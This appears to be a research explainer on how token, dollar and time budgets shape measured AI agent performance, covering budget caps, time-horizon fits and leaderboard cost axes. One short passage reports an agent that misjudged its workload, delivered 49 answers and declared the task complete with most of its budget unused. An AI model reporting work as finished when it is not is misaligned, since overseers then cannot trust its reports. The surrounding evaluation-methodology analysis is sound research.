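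*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes a way to test whether a run that has got stuck is worth continuing. The experimenters cut off a model's reasoning after *t* tokens and have the model continue from that point four times, each time with up to *B* more tokens. They compare the success rate of these continuations with that of fresh attempts allowed *t* + *B* tokens. If the continuations do better, the partial work was worth keeping. Without the fresh attempts, a tester could credit the early reasoning with a success that was due to the extra tokens.

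### One run read at many points, or new runs for each budget

At 1 million tokens, the AISI curve shows what agents with a budget of up to 30 million had achieved by that point. Agents limited to 1 million would get the same score if nothing in a run depends on the remaining budget. That is nearly true of an agent that doesn't know its budget, but one that does may behave quite differently. With 1 million tokens it might submit a rough answer just before running out, whereas with 30 million it would still be reading the documentation at that point and would score zero. In that case, the curve is too low at small budgets and exaggerates the benefit of additional tokens.

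Running the model separately at each budget avoids the problem. If each budget is ten times the last, the smaller runs add little to the cost of the largest, but if each is only twice the last, they double that cost. The drawback is that chance affects each point separately, so the curve can rise and fall at random. Points read from one set of runs share the same luck, so the whole curve may be too high or too low, but its shape is fairly steady.

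*VeRO* (2026), a study of agents that improve other agents, uses three separate runs at each budget, which is the number of times the agent may test its changes. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require several steps of tool use, the score on problems held back from the agent rose from 0.119 with two tests to 0.195 with eight. It stayed about level up to 16 tests, then fell to 0.170 with 32. The fall may have happened because the agent fitted its changes too closely to the problems it could see, but three runs are too few to rule out chance.

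More time also lowered some scores in experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues. They gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes in separate runs. One task was to estimate the distances of galaxies from images, using a specialist model that the agent had to find and run. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Agents with no extra instructions averaged −0.43 with 5 minutes and −0.71 with 20. Agents with instructions for loading the specialist model improved from −0.61 to −0.38, and those with a full recipe scored 0.75 at every time limit.

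The averaging may be part of the explanation. These scores cover only the runs that submitted an answer in time. An agent that follows a bad idea and takes 15 minutes to finish is left out of the 5-minute average but lowers the 20-minute average. Wiedmann and colleagues similarly suggest that, without enough information or a capable enough model, extra time may mainly let the agent continue an unproductive approach until it submits. The AISI formula instead counts an unfinished run as zero, so on a benchmark without negative scores, a late submission can only raise the curve or leave it level.

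A curve from one set of long runs can fall too, if the tester scores the agent's current work instead of its best so far. *SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents act on 3D scenes, scores checkpoints from finished runs as if the step limit had been anywhere from 10 to 150. Overall scores rose by 12 to 28 points across that range, and the ranking changed as the limit increased. On one group of tasks, though, the change ranged from a gain of 6.1 points to a loss of 3.0, depending on the setup, and scoring the best work so far would have hidden the loss.

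### Telling the model its budget

If agents plan around their budget, telling them the limit will change the curve a tester measures. The evidence on how much it changes is mixed.

The largest effect comes from agents that search the web. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited searches and page visits and added a counter that showed the agent, after every tool call, how many it had used and how many were left. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. On BrowseComp, a set of hard-to-find facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance curve levelled off at a limit of 100 calls per tool without the counter, but kept rising beyond that when the counter was added.

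Without the counter, the score levelled off because the agent stopped well short of its limits, and the difficulty of the questions had little to do with it. The agent was allowed 100 searches and 100 page visits, but on average it made 14 searches and 1.4 visits before it either settled on an answer or got stuck. Raising a limit that the agent doesn't reach can't improve its score. On a published chart, this plateau would look the same as one where the model had reached the limit of its ability.

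Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, found no benefit from telling agents their budget when they controlled for the effect of adding any message at all, which Liu and colleagues had not done. Their agents repaired short programs under a strict token cap. Some received no message about the cap, some received a sentence stating it, and some received an unrelated sentence of similar length, saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. The agents solved 53.5% of the tasks with no message, 57.9% with the budget sentence and 60.7% with the unrelated one. The budget sentence seemed to help by 4.4 points compared with no message but to hurt slightly compared with the unrelated sentence, although the latter difference is within the range of chance. A running countdown of the remaining tokens did no better than a neutral line in the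 same place.

This casts some doubt on the web-search result. The counter came with advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of what was left, so the gain may come partly from the advice, or from adding any text at all. The continued rise at large budgets is harder to explain this way. The two experiments also put agents in nearly opposite situations. The program-repair cap allowed about two attempts, which leaves little to plan, and the main model was a small open one. The search agents had far more budget than they were using, so a reminder of it gave them a reason to continue. Two such different settings are not enough to support a general rule, but knowing the budget seems most likely to matter where agents would otherwise stop early.

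An agent also has to be able to use the information. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to estimate their remaining budget at each step, as a range, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents a budget of 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into cheap, scalable tools. Many runs hit the limit, and some agents did substantially better when the testers let them continue. Another agent concluded that its workload had 49 items when it had millions, so it delivered 49 answers and declared the task complete with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

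## Tokens, money or time on the horizontal axis

The AISI curves have tokens on the horizontal axis, which works well for comparing a model with itself. But the same number of tokens can require very different amounts of money, time and computation on different models, so the choice of axis can determine which model looks more efficient.

Two hypothetical systems reach the same score on the same task. System A generates 2 million tokens at $10 per million, at 50 tokens a second. System B generates 6 million tokens at $2 per million, in ten parallel streams of 100 tokens a second each.

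| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 million | 6 million |
| Cost | $20 | $12 |
| Running time | 11 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Running time in a single stream | 11 hours | 17 hours |

A uses fewer tokens, but B costs less and finishes sooner. B is faster only because it works in parallel, and in a single stream it would take longer than A.

### Total tokens and output tokens

Tokens are easy to record, and the count doesn't change when a provider changes its prices or its servers are busy. This makes tokens a good axis for comparing effort settings or scaffolds on one model.

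The same text can come to a different number of tokens in different models. Each model has a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude Opus 4.7. The company said that the same text could come to between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens as before. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the developer Simon Willison counted 7,335 tokens in a long set of instructions with the new tokenizer, 1.46 times the 5,039 he counted with the old one. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports an average ratio of 1.325 for material from real coding sessions and a ratio of 1.47 for technical documentation. Opus 4.7 would therefore sit well to the right of Opus 4.6 on a token axis even if the two models read and wrote the same words.

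A tester can convert every model's token count to a single tokenizer. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* does this for speed, using tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer as the standard unit. Prices still generally refer to each model's own tokens.

A bigger problem is that an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 written by the model and 1,500 returned by its tools. The finished record is 200,000 tokens long, and the model wrote only 50,000 of them. It read the first step's tokens 99 times, the second step's 98 times, and so on, for a total of 9.9 million input tokens. This run would therefore be plotted at almost 10 million on an axis of total tokens, but at 50,000 on an axis of output tokens.

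Providers charge less for most of that rereading, because they can cache (store) the results of processing text the model has already seen. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the run would cost about $51 without caching. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price, it would cost about $7, ignoring any storage charge. An axis of total tokens counts cached and newly written tokens equally, so it can make a long run look far more expensive than it was.

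Output tokens are a better measure than total tokens of how much a model thinks and writes, but they don't capture the work of an agent that reads a large code base and changes three lines. The length of a session's history also matters in ordinary use. Arena, a company that ranks models by how they perform for visitors to its website, reports that about 8% of recent agent sessions ended with at least 1 million input tokens in the last turn. One more short reply in such a session adds at least a million tokens to the total but very few to the output.

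### From tokens to dollars

A company paying for the work will usually want a dollar axis. This axis combines cached, input and output tokens by multiplying each count by its price and adding the results. It also reflects that a token from a large model usually costs more than one from a small model. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that cost per task matters more than cost per token for this reason.

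Price differences can dominate a comparison in dollars, though. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested two Claude models in the same scaffold, Claude Code, on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. Its page *Claude Opus 4.1* lists a score of 42.22% for $331.79, and its page for the successor, *Claude Opus 4.5*, lists 77.78% for $87.16. Anthropic charged a third as much per token for the newer model, which alone would have cut the cost to about $111. The further drop of about 21% presumably came from using fewer tokens, so the newer model would look almost four times as cheap on a dollar axis but only slightly more economical on a token axis.

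Some providers sell the same model at two speeds. *Cursor Ships Composer 2* reports that the company Cursor offered a faster version of its coding model, with identical intelligence, for three times the price. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the fast mode of the model's successor costs six times as much for new input and output but only 2.5 times as much for cached input. Switching to the fast mode moves a run left on a time axis and right on a dollar axis, but does not change its position on a token axis. How far it moves on the dollar axis depends on how much cached input the agent rereads.

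Arena (2026) tested 21 combinations of coding models and scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold can change the cost significantly even when success rates are similar. A cost figure therefore describes the combination of model and scaffold.

Most dollar figures also include only the cost of the model. METR recommends including every cost, such as that of running experiments. Experiment costs matter in its own study, in which agents improve the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. One task described in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* is to train a weather-forecasting model, and the agent's token count doesn't include the computation for that training. Small extra costs could reverse the result of the invented example. If every stream needs a test machine that costs $1, System A costs $21 and System B costs $22.

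### Why a dollar axis needs a date

Even a complete cost figure goes out of date when prices change. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 at a promotional price. Artificial Analysis calculated in *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) that without the promotion the model would cost more per task than Opus 4.8, which scored higher on Artificial Analysis' index. A buyer comparing the two on cost could have reached a different conclusion after the promotion ended, though neither model had changed.

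The price of a given level of performance changes much faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models had used on three benchmarks. They multiplied the two to get the cost of running each benchmark once, and fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

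Here logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and β₂ shows how fast the cost of reaching the same score changes. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For these, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, and 11.7 on mock AIME problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, is 4.7, but it comes from only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

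If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, the score that cost System A $20 will cost $2 to $4 a year later. The saving comes mainly from switching to a newer model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a developer changing the token price of an existing proprietary model. An old dollar chart may therefore still show the correct costs for the models on it but greatly overstate what it now costs to reach the same scores.

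Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model *rose* by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. This can happen even as a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. If the price of computation falls to a tenth, but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

The share of progress in scores that came from higher spending is less clear. On GPQA Diamond, the yearly improvement in logit(score) was 1.30 before adjusting for cost and 0.68 after, so about half of the improvement was associated with more expensive runs. For mock AIME problems, the adjustment only reduced the trend from 2.6 to 2.2. Among the seven models that had set a new record on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for cost made no difference. Seven models are too few to settle the question, but this result makes the estimate of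 one half less certain. The data also end a year before the models of late 2026 and mostly cover short questions, so the exact rates may not apply to today's agents.

### Running time and computation

Running time matters most to a person waiting for a result or to a tester who has to finish before the next release. Some benchmarks set their budgets in hours. *EdgeBench (2026)* lets agents run for at least 12 hours on each of its 134 tasks, and FrontierSWE v2 has a limit of 20 hours.

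If a benchmark sets a limit in hours, a model could do better just because its provider's servers are faster. In 20 hours, a model that writes without interruption at 50 tokens a second produces 3.6 million tokens, and one at 100 tokens a second produces 7.2 million. The difference may come from the hardware or from batching, in which a provider processes many users' requests together. Larger batches make each token cheaper but usually slow down the output for each user.

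Parallel work saves time only if the task can be divided. If a share *f* of the tokens has to be written in sequence and the rest can be split evenly among *k* streams, then

running time = tokens × (f + (1 − f) / k) / speed per stream

System B takes 1.7 hours only if *f* is zero. If a fifth of its work had to be done in sequence, it would take 4.7 hours. The number of tokens, the cost and the amount of computation would stay the same.

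Some published running times are calculated rather than measured. Artificial Analysis calculates its time per task by dividing the number of output tokens by the speed at which the provider delivers them, according to its Japanese-language page *モデル比較*. This leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for a program to compile or a test to finish. The 44.1 minutes per task for Fable 5.2 was presumably calculated this way.

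Raw computation, the number of arithmetic operations, doesn't depend on prices, server load or parallel streams. It is the axis for researchers who want to know whether a method has become more efficient. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

where the active parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model that it uses for each token. Cursor's Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, so it needs roughly 64 billion operations for each one. The approximation leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, which can be substantial in long agent runs. And equal numbers of operations can still take different amounts of time and electricity on different chips.

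Outsiders can rarely use this axis, because most developers of closed models don't publish the number of parameters. Gundlach and colleagues tried to use prices as a proxy. They chose models whose weights anyone can download, reasoning that competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

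### What leaderboards plot in late 2026

Four prominent leaderboards now plot performance against dollars. They count the dollars differently.

| Leaderboard | Cost on the axis | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Weighted average per task on its index | Costs follow current prices and caching |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Cost per task | Omits systems that cost $10,000 or more to run |
| FrontierCode | Average per task, on a logarithmic axis | Scaffolds differ between models |
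| Agent Arena | Median per task over the last 14 days | Users choose the tasks |

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began to report cost, time and output tokens per task for every model on its index. It originally divided each total by the number of tasks, but the cost figure now also reflects each benchmark's weight in the index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company combines the token counts from its tests with live measurements of how often a provider's cache is used. A model's cost per task can therefore change after testing. An updated cost is useful to someone buying access today, but a reader comparing charts from different months may mistake a new price for a change in the model.

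ARC Prize was already plotting cost when it tested o3. Some costs on its current leaderboard are provisional and based on an earlier model's prices. Its ARC-AGI-3 results also come from two scaffolds. One carries forward notes the model chose to keep, and the other preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. *What FrontierCode Actually Tells* describes the benchmark's chart, which has a point for each effort level. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times at every level and used its best level for the headline score, as they explain in *Introducing FrontierCode*. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, but GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the tokens. Taking the best level slightly favours models with more levels, because each extra level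 is another chance to average high by luck. It also hides reversals like the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the scaffolds include Claude Code, Codex and Devin, and that Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

On all four boards, the horizontal position shows the resources a model used, which may be far less than it was allowed. Artificial Analysis, for example, gives agents up to 500 turns on its main set of office tasks. A model that stops after 20 turns without finishing appears as a cheap model with a low score. METR adds that a model can be given the same budget for every task or an average budget divided among tasks by difficulty, and that these two ways of using it can produce different curves.

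A tester can plot the same results against more than one measure. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE (2026), readers can switch the horizontal axis between cost, output tokens and the number of steps the agent took.

### Agent Arena and real use

Unlike the other three, Agent Arena gets its data from people using agents for their own work. For each session, Arena picks the main model at random. It then measures signals such as whether the user approved the result and whether the agent called tools that don't exist. A model's "net improvement" on a signal is the difference between its average result and the average for a baseline, typically a uniform mix of the available models. Arena averages the signals to get the overall score.

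In an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort ranked first, with a net improvement of 20.35% at a median cost of $6.17 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 13.72% for $0.75. Arena also offers the plot with output tokens on the horizontal axis.

Because Arena assigns the models at random, the vertical position is a fair estimate of the effect of choosing one model over another for these users. The number of tokens isn't assigned at random, but depends on what the user wants and how the conversation goes. Someone who asks for a mobile app will use far more tokens than someone who asks for one illustration, and the app is probably more likely to go wrong. More tokens could therefore go together with worse results even if extra tokens helped on every task. More tokens can also go together with better results, when users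 give more work to an agent that is doing well. The plot therefore shows an association between improvement and tokens, but not how much a given model would improve with a larger token budget.

Users' behaviour affects the cost figures too. Arena's *Agent Categories and Cost* explains that later tasks in a session cost more because the model has a longer record to read. People stay longer with models they like, so a plain average would make good models look expensive. To reduce this effect, Arena counts at most the first three tasks of each session. It also found that some models with low list prices are expensive in practice because they take more steps or need more correction.

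The closest thing to a performance curve in the October snapshot is GPT-6 Luna at three effort levels. It scored −4.80% at $0.01 per task, −1.04% at $0.02 and +2.86% at $0.08. These results cover only one model at very low cost. If Arena assigned the effort levels at random over the same period, the effort setting caused the differences in score.

Comparisons between dates are less reliable. On August 13, the top model in Arena (2026) had a net improvement of 12.19% at $1.78 per task. By October, a higher net improvement was available for less than half that cost, while the top model cost more than three times as much as August's. This looks like the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found, but the mix of models in the baseline had changed. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) also records new definitions for two of the signals, on September 30 and October 12, and Arena updated its method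 again in November.

### What to state beside the curve

A complete entry for System B might read: "6 million output tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer; $12 at list prices on December 5, 2026, excluding experiments; 1.7 hours in ten parallel streams." For a real agent, it would also need the number of new and cached input tokens, the scaffold, the effort level, and whether the figure on the axis is a limit or the average amount used. The hardware matters if the axis is time or computation, or if the agent runs its own experiments. Testers who pay a provider's list price often can't find out which chips the model ran on, but they can report the measured speed instead. Publishing token counts by type matters most for later readers, who can then recalculate the cost at the prices of their day.

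## How a budget cap cuts off the longest tasks

A token count published beside a score shows how many tokens a run used. If the run stopped at a cap, the count shows only the tester's limit, and the agent might have succeeded with more tokens. Long tasks tend to need the most tokens, so they reach a cap first. The results then list a failure, as they would for an agent that lacked the ability to do the task.

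For a cap of *B* tokens,

measured success rate = P(solves the task eventually) × P(needs at most B tokens, if it solves it)

Suppose an agent would eventually solve 80% of both the one-hour and the 20-hour tasks in a suite. Of the tasks it would solve, it might finish nine-tenths of the one-hour ones within a cap of 2.5 million tokens, but none of the 20-hour ones. It would then score 72% on the short tasks and 0% on the long ones, and most readers would conclude that it can't do 20-hour tasks.

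*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports a small-scale case in which agents had to build simulations with a cap of 115,000 output tokens. One model, Flash-Next, succeeded in 1 of 48 runs because it used up its tokens before writing anything. With the cap doubled, it succeeded in 32 of 62 runs on one computer and 9 of 10 on two. Doubling the cap also cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of at least eight, since failed runs use energy too. In four further runs, the instructions still gave the limit as 115,000 while the real cap was 230,000. All four succeeded, compared with 1 of 8 on the same two tasks under the lower cap, so the improvement came from the larger cap itself and not from telling the agent about it.

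The experimenters caution that reaching the cap doesn't by itself show why a run failed, since the cause may also be how the model works with its tools. In 4 of 24 runs, the cap cut off an agent that had already saved a simulation good enough to pass but had kept working. This no longer happened once the agent received a notice about its budget.

### How testers fit a time horizon

Caps matter especially for the time horizon, because it measures capability by the length of tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR. They timed skilled people on software tasks that ranged from a second to 30 hours, and ran each model about eight times on every task. For each model they fitted the curve

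p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task and *t* is the human time, averaged over the people who succeeded. The fit chooses *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from eight to sixteen.

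If *h* is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a 2-hour task and 20% on an 8-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 0.8 and 1.

A run that hits the cap normally counts as a failure in this fit. Most such failures are on long tasks, so they lower the long-task end of the curve and shorten the fitted horizon. METR tries to avoid this. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each task under a token and time limit, then checks whether the model had enough tokens.

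Repeating the runs doesn't reveal whether a budget cap is too low. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A model can fail six runs out of six because it can't do the task or because the cap is too low for the task.

The horizon also depends on what counts as one task. METR doesn't treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. But a token cap applies to the whole run, so an agent that has to do all 1,000 problems in one run could hit the cap even though each problem is well within its horizon.

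### Tokens needed and human time

In July 2026 AISI published evidence that longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it plotted the fewest tokens any agent had used in a successful attempt against the time a skilled person would need. The data covered 20 models for the software tasks and 11 for the cyber tasks. Tokens rose with human time in both sets, though with a lot of scatter. Because even the successes that used the fewest tokens show this pattern, AISI thinks that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, and that wasteful agents are only part of the explanation.

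AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with Irregular in which about 8% of the cyber tasks went unsolved until the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. A tester who capped the budget just below 10 million would have recorded all of these tasks as unsolved.

The Last Ones, the simulated network exercise, is longer still. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both would presumably have scored zero under the 2.5-million-token cap that AISI uses for its time horizons.

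Human time is much less useful for predicting how many tokens a particular task will take. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares experts' time estimates for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with the tokens that agents used on them. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was only 0.32, which means that, ignoring ties, the task with the longer estimate used more tokens in about two out of three pairs of tasks. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. This is compatible with AISI's trend, which covers a far wider range of task lengths. However, a cap will also cut off some tasks that are short for humans but use many tokens.

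### Do token needs grow faster than human time?

AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also gives rough amounts: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour, and billions for a week. These are hard to reconcile. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60-fold and tokens about 1,000-fold, and

log(1,000) / log(60) ≈ 1.7

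From an hour to a 40-hour week, the same calculation gives an exponent of 1.9. On these figures, token needs grow much faster than human time. They would grow more slowly than human time only if the exponent were below 1.

AISI doesn't specify whether its exponent is for predicting tokens from human time or human time from tokens. If it is for predicting tokens, an hour-long task needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a minute-long one, or at most 300,000 if the minute-long task takes 5,000. If it is for predicting human time, the exponent for tokens is the reciprocal, between 1 and 1.4, and the hour-long task needs up to 1.7 million tokens. The second reading is closer to AISI's rough amounts, but the increase in tokens is still less than a factor of 1,000.

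The direction matters because the points are scattered. Let *b* be the slope from fitting log tokens to log human time, and *c* the slope from fitting log human time to log tokens. For ordinary least-squares fits,

b × c = R²

where R² is the share of the variation that the fit explains. Only when all the points lie exactly on a line is *c* equal to 1/*b*.

In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) took 50 mathematics problems from a website that records how quickly people solve them. For each problem, they divided all the tokens a model generated, including those in failed attempts, by its number of correct answers. They then fitted a power law relating tokens per correct answer to the average time of the five fastest human solvers. The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 model configurations, and all five exceptions wrapped a model in a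 more elaborate solving loop.

For GPT-5.4, *b* was 0.644 and R² was 0.541. Swapping the variables and fitting the same points would give a *c* of 0.84, which implies that tokens grow as human time to the power of 1/0.84, or 1.19. An analyst could therefore use the same data to report either that tokens grow more slowly than human time or that they grow faster.

A tester choosing a cap needs to predict how many tokens a task will take from how long it takes a human, as Holmes and Schmitt did. But their exponents may be too low for that purpose, because they left out problems that a model solved in fewer than half its attempts. When they lowered this threshold to a quarter, GPT-5.4's exponent rose from 0.644 to 0.752, partly because the added data were noisier. AISI's plot also omits tasks that no agent solved within its budget.

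Results from The Last Ones fit better with token use growing in proportion to human time. If an hour-long task takes 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task would take 40 million under proportional growth and over 300 million with an exponent of 1.7. The lowest budget at which any model finished was about 30 million tokens. But this is only one exercise, and a model that needed 300 million tokens would have hit the 100-million cap and counted as a failure.

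### Raising the cap from 2.5 to 50 million tokens

AISI also measured how much the cap shortens a time horizon. To get the horizon at a smaller budget, it counted every success that came after that budget as a failure and fitted the curve again. The 80% horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. A 20-fold increase in the cap thus lengthened the horizon 7-fold, which gives an exponent of

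log(7) / log(20) ≈ 0.65

At that rate, doubling the horizon takes about 2.9 times as many tokens. Lyptus Research ran a similar comparison on 291 tasks, which The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

| Model and source | Increase in cap | Horizon at each cap | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, AISI | 2.5 to 50 million | 2 and 14 hours | 0.65 |
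| One recent model, AISI | 2.5 to 50 million | 40 minutes and 4 hours | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Lyptus Research | 2 to 10 million | 3.1 and 10.5 hours | 0.76 |

These exponents don't establish how fast token needs grow with task length. A horizon can grow more slowly than the cap even if token needs are exactly proportional to human time, because a larger cap only helps with tasks the model can solve. An 80% horizon also requires enough tokens for most runs, including slow ones, while AISI's plot of tokens against human time uses the successful run that needed the fewest tokens.

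The 14-hour figure is the least certain in the table. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation from the fitted curve. AISI's method also penalizes extreme estimates, which matters most when a model fails very few tasks.

### A cap can flatten the trend

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon, measured with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In July, it found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

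Making a trend 60% steeper divides its doubling time by 1.6. If the doubling time were 4.8 months at the small cap, it would be 3 months at the large one. Over a year, the horizon would then grow 16-fold at the large cap and less than 6-fold at the small one.

A low cap flattens the trend line because it shortens newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models'. If it divided every horizon by the same number, the line would shift down and keep its slope. Suppose that raising the cap lengthens an older model's horizon from 10 to 15 minutes and a newer one's from 2 to 14 hours. The newer model's horizon is then 12 times as long as the older one's at the low cap and 56 times as long at the high cap. On a logarithmic axis, a line through the two models is about 60% steeper at the high cap.

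McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improve more by solving harder tasks and being more reliable than by using fewer tokens. A test with a low cap fully measures the token savings but cuts off many of the harder tasks.

Both slopes are valid measurements of how fast models improve, one under a cap of 2.5 million tokens and the other under a cap of 50 million. Forecasters who want to know when models will manage week-long tasks need the slope at 50 million, because nobody expects an agent to do a week's work in 2.5 million tokens. That slope is also less reliable, since it depends on horizons longer than the suite's longest task. At the smaller cap, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out.

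### How much of the growth comes from spending

If larger budgets lengthen horizons, some of the growth in published horizons may come from testers spending more. To find out how much, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes looking at an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by that horizon in human hours. If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs rise faster, record-setting agents become less competitive with human workers even as their horizons grow.

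METR's total spending doesn't show whether hourly costs are rising, because METR aims to find the best a model can do and may keep spending long after the model's score has stopped rising. Ord instead used a 2025 METR chart of horizon against cost. He estimated that o3 cost about $40 per hour of human work at its cheapest point and $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human engineer. He considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising. But the chart covered few models, and the prices used for OpenAI's models may have been too high.

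AISI's figures point in the same direction for a single generation of models. The smaller cap allows 1.25 million tokens for each human hour of the horizon (2.5 million divided by 2), and the larger cap allows 3.6 million, nearly three times as much. The increase in tokens actually used may be smaller, because many runs finish well below the cap. In AISI's earlier tests with a 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Even several failed attempts at that price would cost far less than 14 hours of an expert's time.

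The cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months under a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, so a rising token limit can't explain the growth. Higher spending could still have contributed if newer models used more of the same allowance or cost more per token. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the share of progress due to higher spending differed between science questions and mathematics, and it probably differs just as much between sets of long tasks.

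### Errors in human time

The human task times used to calculate a time horizon are often estimates. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the times in METR's suite are estimates. The share is much higher for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours.

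The time a task takes also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A 10-hour horizon based on newcomers' times could therefore correspond to two hours or less for someone who knows the code.

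Such errors affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error in human times shifts all the models' horizons in roughly the same way, whereas a cap lowers the newest models' horizons most. METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check this.

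Even when human task times are measured perfectly, a longer task isn't always harder for a model. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship in METR's fit with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly rose with length among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and count equally in a doubling time.

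### When models stop failing

Estimating a time horizon also requires the model to fail some tasks. If it solves nearly every task in the suite, very different horizons fit the results almost equally well. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

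AISI keeps its cap at 2.5 million tokens partly for this reason. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take a person eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. The cap caused all its recorded failures on the sixth, which it solved on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

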